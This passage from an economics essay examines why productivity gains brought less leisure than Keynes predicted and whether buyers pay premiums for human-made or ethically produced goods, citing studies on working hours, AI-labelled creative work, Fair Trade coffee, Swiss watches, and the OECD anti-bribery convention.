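Legal control can also fail if the people and money a company needs can leave. OpenAI's non-profit board had full authority to dismiss its chief executive, Sam Altman, and did so in November 2023. Nearly all the staff then threatened to quit, and Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, offered to hire them. Altman was back within five days, and most of the directors who had removed him left the board.

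Anthropic has tried to deal with this by giving some power to a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members have no financial stake in the company. Anthropic describes the trust as an independent body that holds the company to its mission. According to Mowshowitz, the founders will keep control through a special class of share for as long as enough of them remain, and together with the employees they can overrule the trust. This protects the company from outside shareholders, but the protection depends on the founders resisting the same temptations, and founders and employees who own shares worth billions could lose a lot of money if an ethical limit is expensive.

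An industrial foundation goes further, because the people who control it can't profit personally from abandoning its charter. It can still make bad decisions or interpret the charter loosely. Setting one up also requires an owner to give the company away for good, which few want to do. Carlsbergfondet cites Thomsen's rough estimate that the world has 4,300 independent foundation-owned companies, or about one in 50,000.

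## Why higher productivity brought less leisure than predicted

Few companies bind themselves to ethical limits, but almost everyone values free time, and economists have more than a century of figures on it. In *Economic Possibilities for our Grandchildren* (1930), the economist John Maynard Keynes forecast that, barring major wars and a large rise in population, living standards in "progressive countries" would be four to eight times as high in a hundred years. He expected people that rich to lose interest in earning more and to share out the remaining work in "three-hour shifts or a fifteen-hour week", since most of them would still want something to do.

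Until then, Keynes wrote, avarice and usury must be "our gods for a little longer still", because only they could lead people out of economic necessity. This is an accumulate-first strategy for a whole society, and Keynes saw how it could go wrong. He retold a Lewis Carroll story in which a professor owes his tailor £2,000 and offers to double it if the tailor waits another year. The tailor agrees, as he has for years, and the professor expects him to die unpaid. In Bostrom's scenario of all work and no fun, competition likewise keeps everyone putting off enjoyment.

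Keynes was right about income. Ramey and Francis (2009) calculated that American output per hour had already reached 5.6 times its 1930 level, and average incomes in Britain and the United States are now within the range he predicted. But working hours have fallen much less than he expected. The table gives average annual hours per worker from Huberman and Minns (2005), *Hours of Work in Old and New Worlds*.

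| Country | 1870 | 1929 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 3,096 | 2,316 | 1,878 |
| Britain | 2,755 | 2,257 | 1,653 |
| France | 3,168 | 2,198 | 1,443 |
| Germany | 3,284 | 2,128 | 1,463 |

Working fifteen hours every week comes to 780 hours a year. In 2024, average annual hours were about 1,800 in the United States and 1,330 in Germany, according to the OECD. Since 1929, German hours have fallen about three-fifths of the way to Keynes's figure and American hours about a third of the way.

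### What counts as leisure

Hours per worker can fall while the population as a whole works as much as before, if more people take jobs. People may also spend their time away from a job on school or housework. Ramey and Francis therefore estimated how Americans aged 14 and over divided their whole week.

| Average hours per week | 1900 | 1930 | 2005 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid work and unpaid work in family businesses | 27.7 | 24.5 | 23.0 |
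| School | 0.8 | 1.7 | 2.7 |
| Housework and care | 22.8 | 22.7 | 22.2 |
| Leisure | 36.9 | 39.5 | 40.6 |

The rest of the week goes to commuting, sleep, meals and washing. On these figures, leisure rose by only 3 per cent between 1930 and 2005.

Adults aged 25 to 54 did as much paid work in 2005 as in the early 1900s, about 31 hours a week, because women's paid hours rose as men's fell. Women of that age cut their housework from 50 hours to 31, but men increased theirs from 4 to 17. Teenagers worked less but spent more time at school. Most of the gain went to people over 65, who had 14 more hours of leisure a week than in 1900. Ramey and Francis estimated that an American born in 2000 would have almost 50 per cent more leisure over a lifetime than one born in 1890, almost entirely because of longer life. The early figures for housework are rough, but even extreme assumptions would change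 the estimate of average leisure in 1900 by only two or three hours a week.

Whether school should count as work is debatable. A sixteen-year-old mill worker in 1900 might well have regarded ten years of school as leisure. But students also study to earn more later, and if rivals for the same jobs stay in school longer, some of that study is competition too.

### Income and substitution effects

Higher pay affects working hours in two opposite ways. Suppose a machinist earns 10 an hour and works 50 hours a week. If an aunt gives her another 500 a week, she might cut her hours to 30 because she can afford more free time. This is the income effect. Now suppose that, instead of getting the gift, she has her wage doubled to 20. Working 50 hours would again bring her 1,000 a week, but each hour off now costs her 20 in lost pay instead of 10. This is the substitution effect, and it might raise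 her hours from 30 to 44. She would then have 6 more hours of leisure and 380 more in pay each week than she did before the raise.

Keynes expected the income effect to be much stronger than the substitution effect. In *Labor Supply in the Past, Present, and Future*, Boppart and Krusell (2020) report that it has been only slightly stronger. They found that hours worked fall by a little less than 0.5 per cent a year across countries and over the long run, with the postwar United States as an exception. If the 48-hour week that was usual in 1929 shrank by 0.45 per cent a year, it would fall to about 31 hours after a century and reach 15 hours only around 2190.

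Comparisons between countries gave this account some support. Bick, Fuchs-Schündeln and Lagakos (2016), in *How do Hours Worked Vary with Income?*, used comparable surveys from 48 countries and found that adults worked 28.5 hours a week in the poorest third and 18.9 in the richest third. In most countries, better-paid workers also worked shorter hours, but in the richest countries they worked as long as others or longer.

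*How Much Does the World Work?* (Gethin and Saez, 2026) casts doubt on the income effect with data from 160 countries. Teenagers and old people work less in rich countries, but differences in schooling and pensions account for this. Adults aged 20 to 59 don't work less as their countries develop, because women's paid hours rise as men's fall. Where hours do fall in the richest countries, Gethin and Saez attribute most of the decline to rules on overtime, holidays and maximum hours. But people who want more leisure may also vote for such rules, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the rules from the effect of that preference.

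Lottery prizes offer a more direct test because they raise income without changing the wage. *Labor Supply Across Countries and Over Time* (Fukui, 2026) describes a study of 90,731 American winners, who earned 52 cents less for each extra dollar of unearned income. That response is large, but Fukui's calculations imply that it is too weak to outweigh the substitution effect, so rising wages alone would make people work slightly more. If that is right, the long decline in hours needed unions, laws and public pensions as well as higher wages.

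### Who got the free time

Americans who earned the most gained the least leisure. *Measuring Trends in Leisure* (Aguiar and Hurst, 2006) found that leisure grew between 1965 and 2003 by the equivalent of five to ten extra weeks of holiday a year, and that the least educated gained the most. Ramey and Francis found less growth over the same period, mainly because they counted child care as housework.

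In *The Increase in Leisure Inequality*, Aguiar and Hurst (2008) found that nearly all of the average gain in leisure had come before 1985. Over the next twenty years, men who hadn't finished high school gained 8 hours of leisure a week, while men with college degrees lost 6. Changes in employment, such as job loss and disability, explain about two-thirds of the less-educated men's gain, so not all of it was welcome, but they explain none of the graduates' loss. Graduates' wages were rising faster, so they gave up more pay for each hour off, but many also worked in professions where getting ahead depends partly on working long hours.

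### Choosing goods over time

People may have found more things to buy than Keynes imagined. A family content to live as well as a comfortable family of 1930 could have worked far fewer hours, but it would have gone without antibiotics, air travel and a washing machine. Work may also have become less unpleasant, which would make long hours less of a sacrifice. In a 1985 survey that Ramey and Francis cite, Americans rated their enjoyment of work at 7 out of 10, compared with 7.8 for television and 4.8 for laundry.

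Average income also exaggerates what most families had to spend. Friedman (2015) argued in *Work and Consumption in an Era of Unbalanced Technological Advance* that Keynes overlooked inequality. When most of the gains go to the top, the typical worker isn't rich enough to want a fifteen-hour week. This probably explains part of the American shortfall in recent decades, but not why the best-paid people gave up leisure.

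Keynes distinguished needs that people feel regardless of what others have from the desire to feel superior to others, and he accepted that the second might be insatiable. In 2005 Samuel Bowles and Yongjin Park tested a version of this idea using manufacturing hours in ten rich countries between 1963 and 1998, and found that hours were longer where incomes were more unequal. Bowles and Park suggested that people work longer to keep up with the spending of those richer than themselves. If everyone works five more hours a week to buy a better car, nobody gains an advantage over their neighbours, and everyone loses five hours of leisure a week.

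Inequality could also lengthen hours by raising the reward for promotion, which would produce the same pattern. Linda Bell and Richard Freeman proposed this explanation for the gap between American and German hours. Huberman and Minns found longer hours alongside wider wage gaps in the United States and Canada between 1870 and 1900, but the reverse in Australia.

### When rivals set the hours

In some jobs, a person who goes home early loses the job or the promotion to someone who stays. Landers, Rebitzer and Taylor (1996), in *Rat Race Redux*, studied this in large American law firms. Junior lawyers, called associates, either become partners after some years or have to leave. Partners share the firm's income, so each wants the others to work hard. They can't tell which associates will still work hard after promotion, so they judge partly by the hours associates bill to clients.

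Suppose that all associates would prefer to work 45 hours a week and that partnership is worth 1,000 to each of them. Each weekly hour beyond 45 leaves an ordinary associate worse off by 50, counting both lost free time and pay, but a keen one by only 20. An ordinary associate will therefore work up to 20 extra hours for a partnership. To promote only the keen ones, the firm has to expect more than 65 hours, which reduces what each of them gains from partnership by just over 400. If the firm could identify keen lawyers another way, all of them could work 45 hours.

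A single firm can't easily escape this. If it lets associates go home at six, it attracts lawyers who want shorter hours, and its partners then have to share their income with them. Landers and her co-authors asked associates whether they would rather take a small improvement in their terms of employment as higher pay or shorter hours. About two-thirds chose shorter hours, so they were working longer than they wanted at their existing pay, as the theory predicts.

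*Allocating Effort and Talent in Professional Labor Markets* proposes a less wasteful reason for the long hours. Outstanding partners are worth far more than competent ones, and an associate who handles more cases reveals sooner which kind she will be. The firm then learns about her talent as well as her willingness to work. This could make some of the long hours worthwhile for the firm and its clients, but it doesn't make them easier for associates to refuse.

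In 2014 the economist Claudia Goldin described a related pressure in law, finance and business, where someone who works 60 hours a week may earn well over twice as much as someone who works 30, because clients want the same person available whenever they call. A parent who needs predictable hours therefore earns less per hour, as well as losing pay for the hours not worked. Pharmacy once had some of this problem, but chain stores, standard medicines and shared computer records made it easy for one pharmacist to take over from another. Part-time pharmacists now earn nearly as much per hour as full-time ones. Reorganizing work can thus remove the advantage of long hours, even if an employer's rivals are as competitive as before.

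### Europe and the United States

If competition eliminated leisure, countries that take more of it should lose ground. In 2005 Alberto Alesina, Edward Glaeser and Bruce Sacerdote reported that Americans of working age averaged 25.1 hours of work a week and Germans only 18.6. They attributed most of the difference to European unions and labour regulation. During the economic troubles of the 1970s and 1980s, many unions demanded shorter hours to share out the available jobs. The economists also suggested that a day off is worth more when friends and family have the same day off, which would make leisure easier to choose together than alone.

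Edward Prescott had blamed high European taxes, which reduce the reward for an extra hour of work. Gethin and Saez found that people in countries with high taxes on labour work less, but the link disappears after adjusting for regulation and the share of workers in formal jobs. The preference for holidays is also older than modern taxes and welfare states. Huberman and Minns counted an average of 16 days off a year in Europe in 1870, against 7 in the United States, Canada and Australia. By 2000 the averages were 36 and 25. They suggested that people in more spacious countries had easier journeys to work and so minded an extra working day less, though this is hard to test with 14 countries.

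European leisure reduces total output much more than output per hour. By OECD estimates, an hour of work in Germany produces nearly as much as an hour in the United States. If a German produces 95 per cent as much per hour as an American and works 74 per cent as many hours, the German produces about 70 per cent as much in a year. Working less may itself raise output per hour, because tired people get less done, and high unemployment may raise it by removing the least productive workers from the average.

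Shorter hours look like a level cost, which lowers income without making the gap widen every year. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness put output per hour in the European Union at 95 per cent of the American level in 1995, up from 22 per cent in 1945. Western Europe caught up even though it cut its hours sharply over those years. The figure has since fallen below 80 per cent, which the report attributes mainly to Europe's weakness in digital technology. Shorter hours might contribute by slowing research or making start-ups less attractive, but the timing suggests they are not the main cause, because German hours fell faster between 1973 and 1990, while Europe was still catching up, than they have since 2000.

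Europe also enjoyed its holidays under American military protection. Denmark abolished a public holiday, Great Prayer Day, from 2024 to help pay for higher defence spending after Russia's invasion of Ukraine. Losing one day off a year is far from non-stop drudgery. But Danes had observed the holiday since the seventeenth century, and they lost it because of military rivalry, not because what they wanted had changed.

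### Four-day weeks

A company can keep shorter hours more easily if they make its staff more productive. In 2025 Wen Fan, Juliet Schor and colleagues published the largest study yet of four-day weeks, covering 2,896 employees at 141 organizations in six English-speaking countries. The organizations spent about two months cutting unnecessary meetings and other waste, then reduced hours for six months without reducing pay. Employees reported less burnout, more job satisfaction and better health than before, while 285 employees at 12 comparison organizations reported no such changes. Average working time fell by about five hours a week, and people whose hours fell most tended to report the largest improvements.

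The organizations volunteered for the trial, so it presumably left out those that expected a four-day week to ruin them. Employees also knew the trial's purpose and had reason to want it to succeed, since they hoped to keep the extra day off. Neither problem gives much reason to doubt that people like free time at full pay, but both make it hard to predict what would happen at a typical company.

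The study measured well-being and not output, so it provides little evidence about whether a company with a four-day week can keep up with its rivals. A company that goes from 39 hours to 34 has to produce 15 per cent more per hour to keep its output the same. Most of the organizations kept the shorter week after the trial, so their managers evidently thought they could afford it. An office that had been wasting five hours a week in meetings can give its staff that time without losing output, but a nursing home that needs someone on duty all night has to hire more people to shorten its week. Rivals that cut the same meetings can either match the free day or use the saved time to produce more.

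### AI and working time

There is little evidence so far that AI has shortened the work week. In 2025 Wei Jiang and three colleagues used American time diaries from 2004 to 2023 and found that people in occupations more exposed to AI worked longer and had less leisure. The increase in working hours was larger where workers or firms faced more competition, as we would expect if competition kept people from taking the saved time as leisure. But the diaries cover only about a year after the release of ChatGPT, and many of the exposed occupations also changed when workers began to work from home.

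Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of 25,000 workers in 11 occupations in Denmark to official employment records. Users of AI chatbots said the tools saved them about 3 per cent of their working time, but their recorded hours and pay hardly changed. Most of the saved time apparently went to other tasks.

In February 2026 Aruna Ranganathan and Xingqi Maggie Ye described how this happens, after observing an American technology company with about 200 employees for eight months. People who used AI worked faster, took on tasks that colleagues would once have done, and let work spread into lunch breaks and evenings. Their employer hadn't ordered this. One enthusiastic company is weak evidence about the economy, and all three studies cover a period when AI could do much less than it can now. An AI system that does a whole job could have a very different effect from one that helps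 a person do it, though a worker without wages doesn't necessarily have leisure in Keynes's sense.

### How much leisure competition took

An average American worker puts in about 1,020 hours a year more than Keynes forecast, and an average German worker about 550 more. The difference of 470 hours is nearly half of the American shortfall in leisure. Germany has similar hourly output, so competition between countries did not force Americans to give up those hours. This split is rough, because the German figure includes many part-time workers and so somewhat overstates Germany's advantage in leisure. No rich country has tried anything close to a fifteen-hour week, so we can't tell whether one could keep the other 550 hours as well.

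Competition between workers could still account for some of those 470 hours, since an ambitious lawyer who takes a long holiday falls behind her colleagues unless they take one too. Shortening everyone's hours at once would test this. It should make people worse off if they had freely chosen long hours for the pay, and better off if they were working them only to keep up with one another. Daniel Hamermesh, Daiji Kawaguchi and Jungmin Lee examined laws in Japan and South Korea that made employers pay overtime after fewer hours. Life satisfaction appeared to rise among the workers whom the laws were most likely to affect. The effect was modest, and some of these workers may have been pleased with the extra overtime pay.

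People therefore seem to have traded most of the leisure that Keynes expected for goods, education and longer retirement, and the terms of that trade depended on each country's laws and unions. Competition probably reduced leisure considerably in professions such as law and finance, where the first person to go home is the least likely to be promoted. The associates' answers suggest that people in these professions still wanted a shorter working week even as competition lengthened it.

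## Demand for goods valued for how they are made

A junior lawyer who goes home at six bears the cost herself, because few clients will pay more for a well-rested lawyer. But if buyers care how someone made a bowl or grew a coffee bean, they may pay enough extra to support a producer who could not compete on cost alone.

Suppose a factory can make and sell a bowl for 15, while a potter who works by hand needs 40 for hers. A buyer can't see any difference between the two, but she would pay 30 more for a bowl that a person made. She will therefore pay up to 45, and the potter can stay in business. In general, the potter survives if

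hv + q ≥ c

Here v is what the buyer would pay for the handwork itself, h is how likely she thinks it is that a bowl sold as handmade really is, and c is the extra cost of working by hand. q is how much more she would pay for the potter's bowl than for the factory's if she knew nothing about their origin, and it is negative if she prefers the factory's. Each row of the table after the first changes one number.

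| Situation | Most the buyer will pay | Potter's cost | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| The buyer is sure that a potter made the bowl | 45 | 40 | 5 |
| A quarter of "handmade" bowls are fakes | 37.50 | 40 | −2.50 |
| The buyer likes the factory's glaze better, by 8 | 37 | 40 | −3 |
| The factory's cost falls to 5 | 35 | 40 | −5 |

In the last row, the potter works exactly as before, but she needs a larger premium because the factory bowl is cheaper. That premium keeps rising as machines improve, but it can't exceed 40, because the factory's price can't fall below zero. A potter whose customers value the handwork itself at more than 40 could stay in business even if factory bowls were free.

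### Why the maker matters

Most people think an original painting is worth more than a perfect copy. In *Art and authenticity*, Newman and Bloom (2012) investigated why, using five experiments with imaginary cases in which someone duplicated a painting, a piece of furniture or another object. They found support for two reasons, that people value an original as a unique creative performance and that they value its physical contact with the artist.

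*The Mind in the Object* disputes both explanations. Its experiments suggest that people value an object as the expression of a human mind, and that neither touch nor creative performance accounts for this. The effect appeared for symbolic objects but not for functional or merely decorative ones. If that is right, a woodcarver who makes symbolic objects can charge extra for human work more easily than a toolmaker can.

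The premium for originals also depends on convention. The legal scholar Amy Adler argues that the art market's idea of authenticity is often arbitrary and "ultimately a mutually agreed upon fiction." Adler (2023) extends the argument to digital tokens. A convention can last for centuries, but an artist who depends on one could lose her income without any change in her work.

Affection seems to be part of why people value handmade everyday goods. In four studies, *The Handmade Effect* (Fuchs, Schreier and van Osselaer, 2015) found that people were more attracted to products described as handmade, largely because these seemed to "contain love". The effect remained after the researchers accounted for effort, quality and uniqueness, but it depended on the occasion. People were more willing to buy handmade gifts for those they loved but not for more distant acquaintances, and they paid more for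 handmade products when they wanted to convey love than when they wanted the best-performing product. QUT's *Made with Love* adds that such appeals work on shoppers who choose gifts carefully and should not be aimed at those in a hurry. Makers of handmade goods may therefore sell well before occasions such as Mother's Day but poorly when people are buying for practical use.

### What people say about AI and what they pay

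AI has made it easy to test how much people value human authorship, since researchers can show everyone the same work and change only the label. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) reviews many such experiments. People who thought a machine had made a painting liked it less and rated it less beautiful, less profound and worth less. Researchers have found similar effects for music and news.

The preference for human-made work may reflect a bonus for human work rather than a penalty for AI work. In *Perception of AI-Generated Music* (2025), 178 people rated pieces of music. Their average liking was 2.89 when there was no label, 2.87 when the label named AI and 3.15 when it described the music as a soundtrack. This fits a bonus for human work, but "soundtrack" may also have suggested a professional composer with a film studio's budget.

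Listeners who are not told whether a person or an AI composed a piece make their own guesses, often wrongly. *Understanding Listener Perceptions of AI and Human-Composed Music in Emotional Applications* (2025) found that 80 per cent of such listeners thought a calm piece by a human was by AI. Among those who preferred the AI's calm piece, 94 per cent thought a person had composed it. That belief may have led to their preference or resulted from it.

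In the survey behind *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9 per cent of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work. But they did not have to pay, and experiments with real payments have produced different results.

In *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, Abel and Johnson (2025) had 654 people read part of a short story written by an AI. Some saw it labelled as AI-written and others as human-written. To read the ending, they could give up part of a 50-cent bonus or do a few minutes of dull transcription. Readers who saw the AI label rated the story lower but offered as much money and work to finish it as the others did. This was true even of the 36 per cent who said they valued human writing more. In Bowdoin College's *Do We Care if Creative Work Is AI-Generated?* (2025), Abel and Johnson comment that many consumers "seem unwilling to put their money where their beliefs are".

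*Creative destruction* (2026) reports a market experiment with computer games. Buyers who didn't know who had designed the games would pay 6.8 cents more for those designed by AI than for those designed by people, and buyers who did know would pay 6.0 cents more. In a later study, telling buyers that the human designer would receive their payment made no difference either. In the inequality, q was negative and v was close to zero. The estimate of v is rough. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of about 6 cents around the 0.8-cent difference, so the experiment could have missed a modest preference for human designers.

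These experiments are evidence that labeling cheap entertainment as human-made won't do much to protect the people who make it. They are less informative about expensive or personal goods, because a stranger's short story costs a few cents, can't be displayed on a wall, and won't improve anyone's opinion of the buyer.

### Fair Trade coffee

Supermarkets provide better evidence about purchases, because shoppers spend their own money and usually don't know they are being studied. *Consumer Demand for Fair Trade* (Hainmueller, Hiscox and Sequeira, 2015) reports two experiments in 26 American stores in 2008 and 2009. The Fair Trade label is meant to show that farmers received a guaranteed minimum price and used no forced or child labour. Each store displayed the label on two bulk coffees for four weeks and a plain label of the same size on the same coffees for another four, in random order.

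At unchanged prices, the Fair Trade label raised sales by almost 10 per cent. The researchers then raised the prices by a dollar a pound and told shoppers that the extra money supported Fair Trade. Sales of the more expensive coffee, a French roast, held steady when its price rose from $11.99 to $12.99, although the estimate is imprecise and sales could have fallen by about 13 per cent. Sales of the cheaper blend fell by 30 per cent when its price rose from $10.99 to $11.99, and some of its buyers apparently switched to an unlabelled Colombian coffee that still cost $10.99.

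Past sales suggest that an 8 per cent price rise without the label would have cut sales of the French roast by about a third. Its buyers were therefore paying for something they associated with Fair Trade, while buyers of the cheaper blend reacted much as they would to any price rise. In a 2006 survey that Hainmueller and colleagues cite, more than half of American coffee buyers said they would pay at least a dollar more a pound for Fair Trade coffee. Combined sales in the experiment fell by only about 17 per cent, which seems closer to the survey than the AI experiments would suggest. But these shoppers were the minority of people in the shop who had already chosen one of the two coffees.

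Fair Trade is also cheap to provide. Farmers received a premium of about 20 cents a pound over the market price, which was a fifth of the dollar that the researchers added and less than 2 per cent of the shelf price. Many retailers absorbed this cost. A potter can't do the same, because most of the cost of a bowl is her time. Despite its low cost, Fair Trade coffee had only a little over 3 per cent of the American retail coffee market in the late 2000s, and nearly 20 per cent of the smaller market for specialty coffee. It was uncertain whether the farmers were much better off, because early studies didn't account for differences between farmers who joined the scheme and those who didn't.

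### The return of the mechanical watch

Swiss watchmakers lost much of their market before they found buyers who would pay for an obsolete technology. A mechanical watch runs on a spring and gears. A quartz watch, which keeps time by the steady vibration of a battery-powered crystal, is far more accurate and soon became far cheaper. *Mechanisms of Technology Re-Emergence and Identity Change in a Mature Field* (Raffaelli, 2013) reports that Switzerland's share of world watch exports by value fell from 55 per cent to about 30 per cent within a decade, and that 60 per cent of its watch companies disappeared. Employment in the industry fell from 89,000 in 1970 to 33,000 in 1985, according to *Watch men* (Works in Progress, 2025).

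By 2008, Switzerland again had 55 per cent of watch export value. Mechanical watches made up only 16.5 per cent of the watches it exported but more than 70 per cent of their value. The average export price was $2,612 for a mechanical watch and $211 for a quartz one. To explain the recovery, Raffaelli examined 700 advertisements by Swiss watch companies. In 1984, 8 per cent of them mentioned a mechanical watch, compared with 78 per cent in 2006. The advertisements also shifted from claims about accuracy to claims about heritage and status.

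Blancpain is the purest example of the strategy. Jean-Claude Biver and Jacques Piguet bought the brand for 22,000 francs in 1981 and promised never to make a quartz watch. Ten years later, it had sales of 56 million francs. But mass-produced quartz watches also helped rescue the industry. The cheap plastic Swatch, launched in 1983, restored confidence and brought in cash, some of which companies invested in mechanical watchmaking. The industry as a whole therefore followed something close to an accumulate-first strategy.

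The recovery is also weaker evidence for process values than it first appears. Many buyers wanted a status symbol, and mechanical watches are not necessarily handmade. Works in Progress describes how the company behind Swatch moved production into a few automated plants and stopped even Omega from making its own movements, the working parts inside a watch. The recovery came too late for many of the people who had lost their jobs, since a watchmaker who was 50 when his employer closed in 1978 would have been 80 in 2008.

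Switzerland now ships about 2 per cent of the world's watches and earns almost 45 per cent of the revenue. According to figures in *Swiss watch exports* (2025), from the industry's trade federation, FH, mechanical watches made up 35 per cent of Swiss watch exports by number in 2024 and 86 per cent by value. Swiss mechanical watches are therefore under 1 per cent of all watches sold but earn a large share of the revenue.

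This market now relies on fewer, more expensive sales. Between 2018 and 2024, exports of mechanical watches fell from 7.5 million to 5.4 million, while their average export price rose from about 2,170 francs to 3,950. There is a limit to what even wealthy buyers will pay. Watches by SJX's *State of the Industry* (2026) reports that most brands did not pass on the rising cost of gold in 2025, and FH's *Swiss watch exports in 2025* records a second yearly fall in export value. There are some signs of demand at lower prices. FH's *Swiss watch exports in the first half of 2026* shows that the number of mechanical watches with export prices below 500 francs rose by 23.8 per cent.

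### Fakes and certificates

A shopper can see the price of coffee before buying it and judge the taste afterwards, but she can't tell from drinking it how much the farmer earned. Economists call this kind of feature a credence attribute. Any producer can claim that its product has such an attribute, and an honest producer with higher costs may go out of business if buyers can't tell which claims are true. Fair Trade addresses this problem by sending inspectors to farms, examining contracts and tracking the coffee to the shop.

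Other labels guarantee less than buyers may assume. "Swiss made" depends mainly on where a company incurs its costs, so goods made by robots in Switzerland can qualify just as goods made by craftsmen there do. FH defends the label by monitoring trade fairs and following police seizures of counterfeits across Asia. "Handmade" is even looser. *Consumers value handmade products* (2015) notes that few products are purely machine-made or handmade, and that managers have "a great deal of freedom" in how they describe them.

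Creative work is harder to police because the finished product reveals little about how it was made. *Dream machine* (2026) describes a survey for the streaming service Deezer in which 97 per cent of listeners couldn't reliably tell AI music from human music, though they were much less willing to engage with a track once they knew AI had made it. As q approaches zero, human musicians can no longer sell on sound alone, and impostors become harder to catch. Honest producers can lose as well. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) points out that buyers on Amazon can't verify who wrote a book, so they may suspect any title.

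Several organizations now offer labels for human work. The Authors Guild, an American writers' association, launched a "Human Authored" mark in January 2025. Writers attest that a person wrote the text, with exceptions for minor uses of AI such as spell-checking, and readers can look the book up in a public database. Not By AI offers badges to anyone who judges that people created at least 90 per cent of their work. Both rely largely on the producer's word. A false declaration can bring legal trouble or embarrassment, but only if someone discovers it, and inspectors can't visit a production site as they can with a farm. A writer could keep drafts as evidence, but an AI can produce drafts too.

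Live work avoids much of this difficulty. People at a piano recital can see who is playing, and a barber's customer knows who is cutting their hair. The market for process values is probably most secure where the buyer is present while the work is done.

### Who will be able to pay

Some economists expect people to keep buying human services however capable machines become. In the 1960s William Baumol observed that a string quartet takes as many players and as much time to perform as ever, while factories need fewer workers for each car. As manufactured goods get cheaper, people can spend a larger share of their income on concerts. In 2024 Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh discussed the possibility that some "nostalgic jobs", such as priest or judge, might survive full automation because people want a human to do them.

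Baumol's musicians were well paid because they could have earned good wages elsewhere. If AI did almost every other job better and more cheaply, potters and violinists would have few alternatives, and their pay could fall a long way. That would lower c and let more buyers afford handmade bowls, but the potters would be poorer.

Carlsmith thinks that people are very unlikely to remain the most efficient workers in almost any role. He said that keeping human labour important in the long run would take "serious massive constraints on competition". Some people reply that everyone will want human priests and poets, but he noted that this assumes people will still have the power to pay them.

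Human workers can't supply that purchasing power by buying from one another. Suppose everyone spends a fifth of their income on human work and the rest on what machines produce. If the owners of capital spend 100, human workers get 20 of it. They spend 4 of that on other human workers, who spend 0.80 in turn, and so on, until total wages come to 25. The market for human work therefore depends on how much the owners have and whether they care who does the work. Even a small share of spending could support a great many potters in comfort if the economy grew a hundredfold, but that share could fall almost to nothing if most of the wealth passed to agents with no interest in bowls made by humans.

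The premium that keeps the potter in business is also a cost to her customers. A customer who buys a bowl for 40 spends 25 more than she needs to. If she would otherwise have spent the 25 on a better car, her savings are no smaller. But if she would have invested it, then like the scrupulous trading house, she falls further and further behind a rival who is happy with factory bowls.

A buyer who cares only about eventually owning handmade bowls may be able to wait. She can use machines to build her wealth first and order the bowls later. But a potter has to earn a living in the meantime, and if most buyers waited, the last people able to teach the craft could die before the orders came.

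## Rules that make every competitor bear the cost

When too few buyers will pay extra for goods made in a particular way, a rule that binds every producer can raise the price enough to cover the extra cost. In Shleifer's example, a bolt of cloth costs 10 to make with adult weavers and 8 with children. If the government bans child labour, everyone's cost is 10. A scrupulous owner still spends 2 more per bolt than she would if she hired children, but so do her rivals, and buyers cover the difference through a higher price. A tax of 2 on each child-made bolt would also remove her disadvantage, though some workshops would go on hiring children.

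A ban works only if breaking it doesn't pay. If inspectors catch a share p of illegal bolts and fine the owner f for each, an illegal bolt costs 8 + pf on average, so honest workshops can compete when pf is at least 2. A fine of 4 is enough if inspectors catch half the illegal bolts. If they catch one in twenty, the fine has to be 40, and many workshops would go bankrupt before they could pay it.

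The ban also has to cover every serious rival. If a foreign workshop employs children and can ship a bolt of cloth for 1, each bolt costs 9 and undercuts everyone who obeys the law. A tariff can protect law-abiding workshops in their home market, but not when they sell abroad.

### America's ban on foreign bribery

In 1977 the United States passed the Foreign Corrupt Practices Act, which forbids American companies to bribe foreign officials to win business. Almost no other country had such a law. D’Souza (2009), in *The OECD Anti-Bribery Convention*, reports that Belgium, France, Germany and several other countries let firms deduct foreign bribes from their taxes. An American company that refused to bribe could therefore lose a contract to a German competitor that paid a bribe and deducted it.

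In *Forbidden Payment* (1995), the economist James Hines used four indicators of business activity to show that American business in bribe-prone countries fell sharply after the law passed. He concluded that the law had weakened American firms without much reducing the importance of bribery. If he is right, the law mostly changed which firms paid the bribes.

Other research casts doubt on the size of this effect. D’Souza points out that studies of the American law covered only one exporting country, used crude measures of corruption and often did not account for worldwide shocks such as the oil crisis. In 2000 the economist Shang-Jin Wei reported that American investors avoided corrupt countries, but not clearly more than investors from other rich countries did, although only the Americans faced a law like this one. The law could still have had an effect if Americans had been unusually willing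 to invest in corrupt countries before 1977. Paul Beck, Michael Maher and Adrian Tschoegl found in 1991 that American exporters lost most where they had no regional advantage, which is consistent with the idea that firms with other strengths can more easily refuse to pay bribes.

### Binding the rivals too

American companies at first wanted Congress to repeal the law. When they gave up hope of that, D'Souza explains, they began to lobby for other countries to adopt the same ban. The result was a 1997 convention of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. The convention required members to make foreign bribery a crime and to let a working group review their enforcement.

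Britain, France, Germany and Japan worried that countries that ratified early would lose trade to those that waited. To keep any country from being bound alone, the negotiators agreed that the convention would take effect only after five of the ten largest exporters, accounting for at least 60 per cent of exports, had ratified it. The convention came into force in February 1999, and its members produced more than three-quarters of the world's exports.

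D'Souza estimated its effect using trade data from 143 exporting and 155 importing countries. Members passed their laws at different times, so she could compare each country's exports before and after its own law. She also compared exports to more corrupt countries with exports to less corrupt ones. After a member banned foreign bribery, its exports to a country about as corrupt as Croatia fell by 5.6 per cent relative to its exports to one about as corrupt as Italy.

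The relative fall was 13.1 per cent for standardized goods and 3.3 per cent for specialized ones. D'Souza suggests that a corrupt official can easily find another supplier of standardized goods who will pay a bribe, or that bribes are easier to hide in specialized deals such as defence projects. The first explanation would mean that the rule left out important rivals, and the second that enforcement missed many bribes. Exporters in Eastern Europe lost a lot of business, while those in Scandinavia showed no statistically significant loss. Firms that had seldom paid bribes would have lost little from the ban and could have gained if it restrained their competitors.

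These figures measure trade, not bribes. In 2018 Nathan Jensen and Edmund Malesky came closer to measuring bribes with a survey of foreign firms in Vietnam that let managers admit bribery without incriminating themselves. They found that firms from member countries bribed less once the working group's reviews became tougher. In a 2021 study, they and two colleagues found signs that firms from non-member countries had begun to bribe more. China has since banned foreign bribery and Russia has joined the convention, but neither has a record of serious enforcement.

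The convention therefore seems to have reduced the disadvantage of refusing to bribe without removing it. An honest firm no longer competes against bribes subsidized by the German tax office, but it may still lose to a firm whose government doesn't prosecute bribery.

### The American pause

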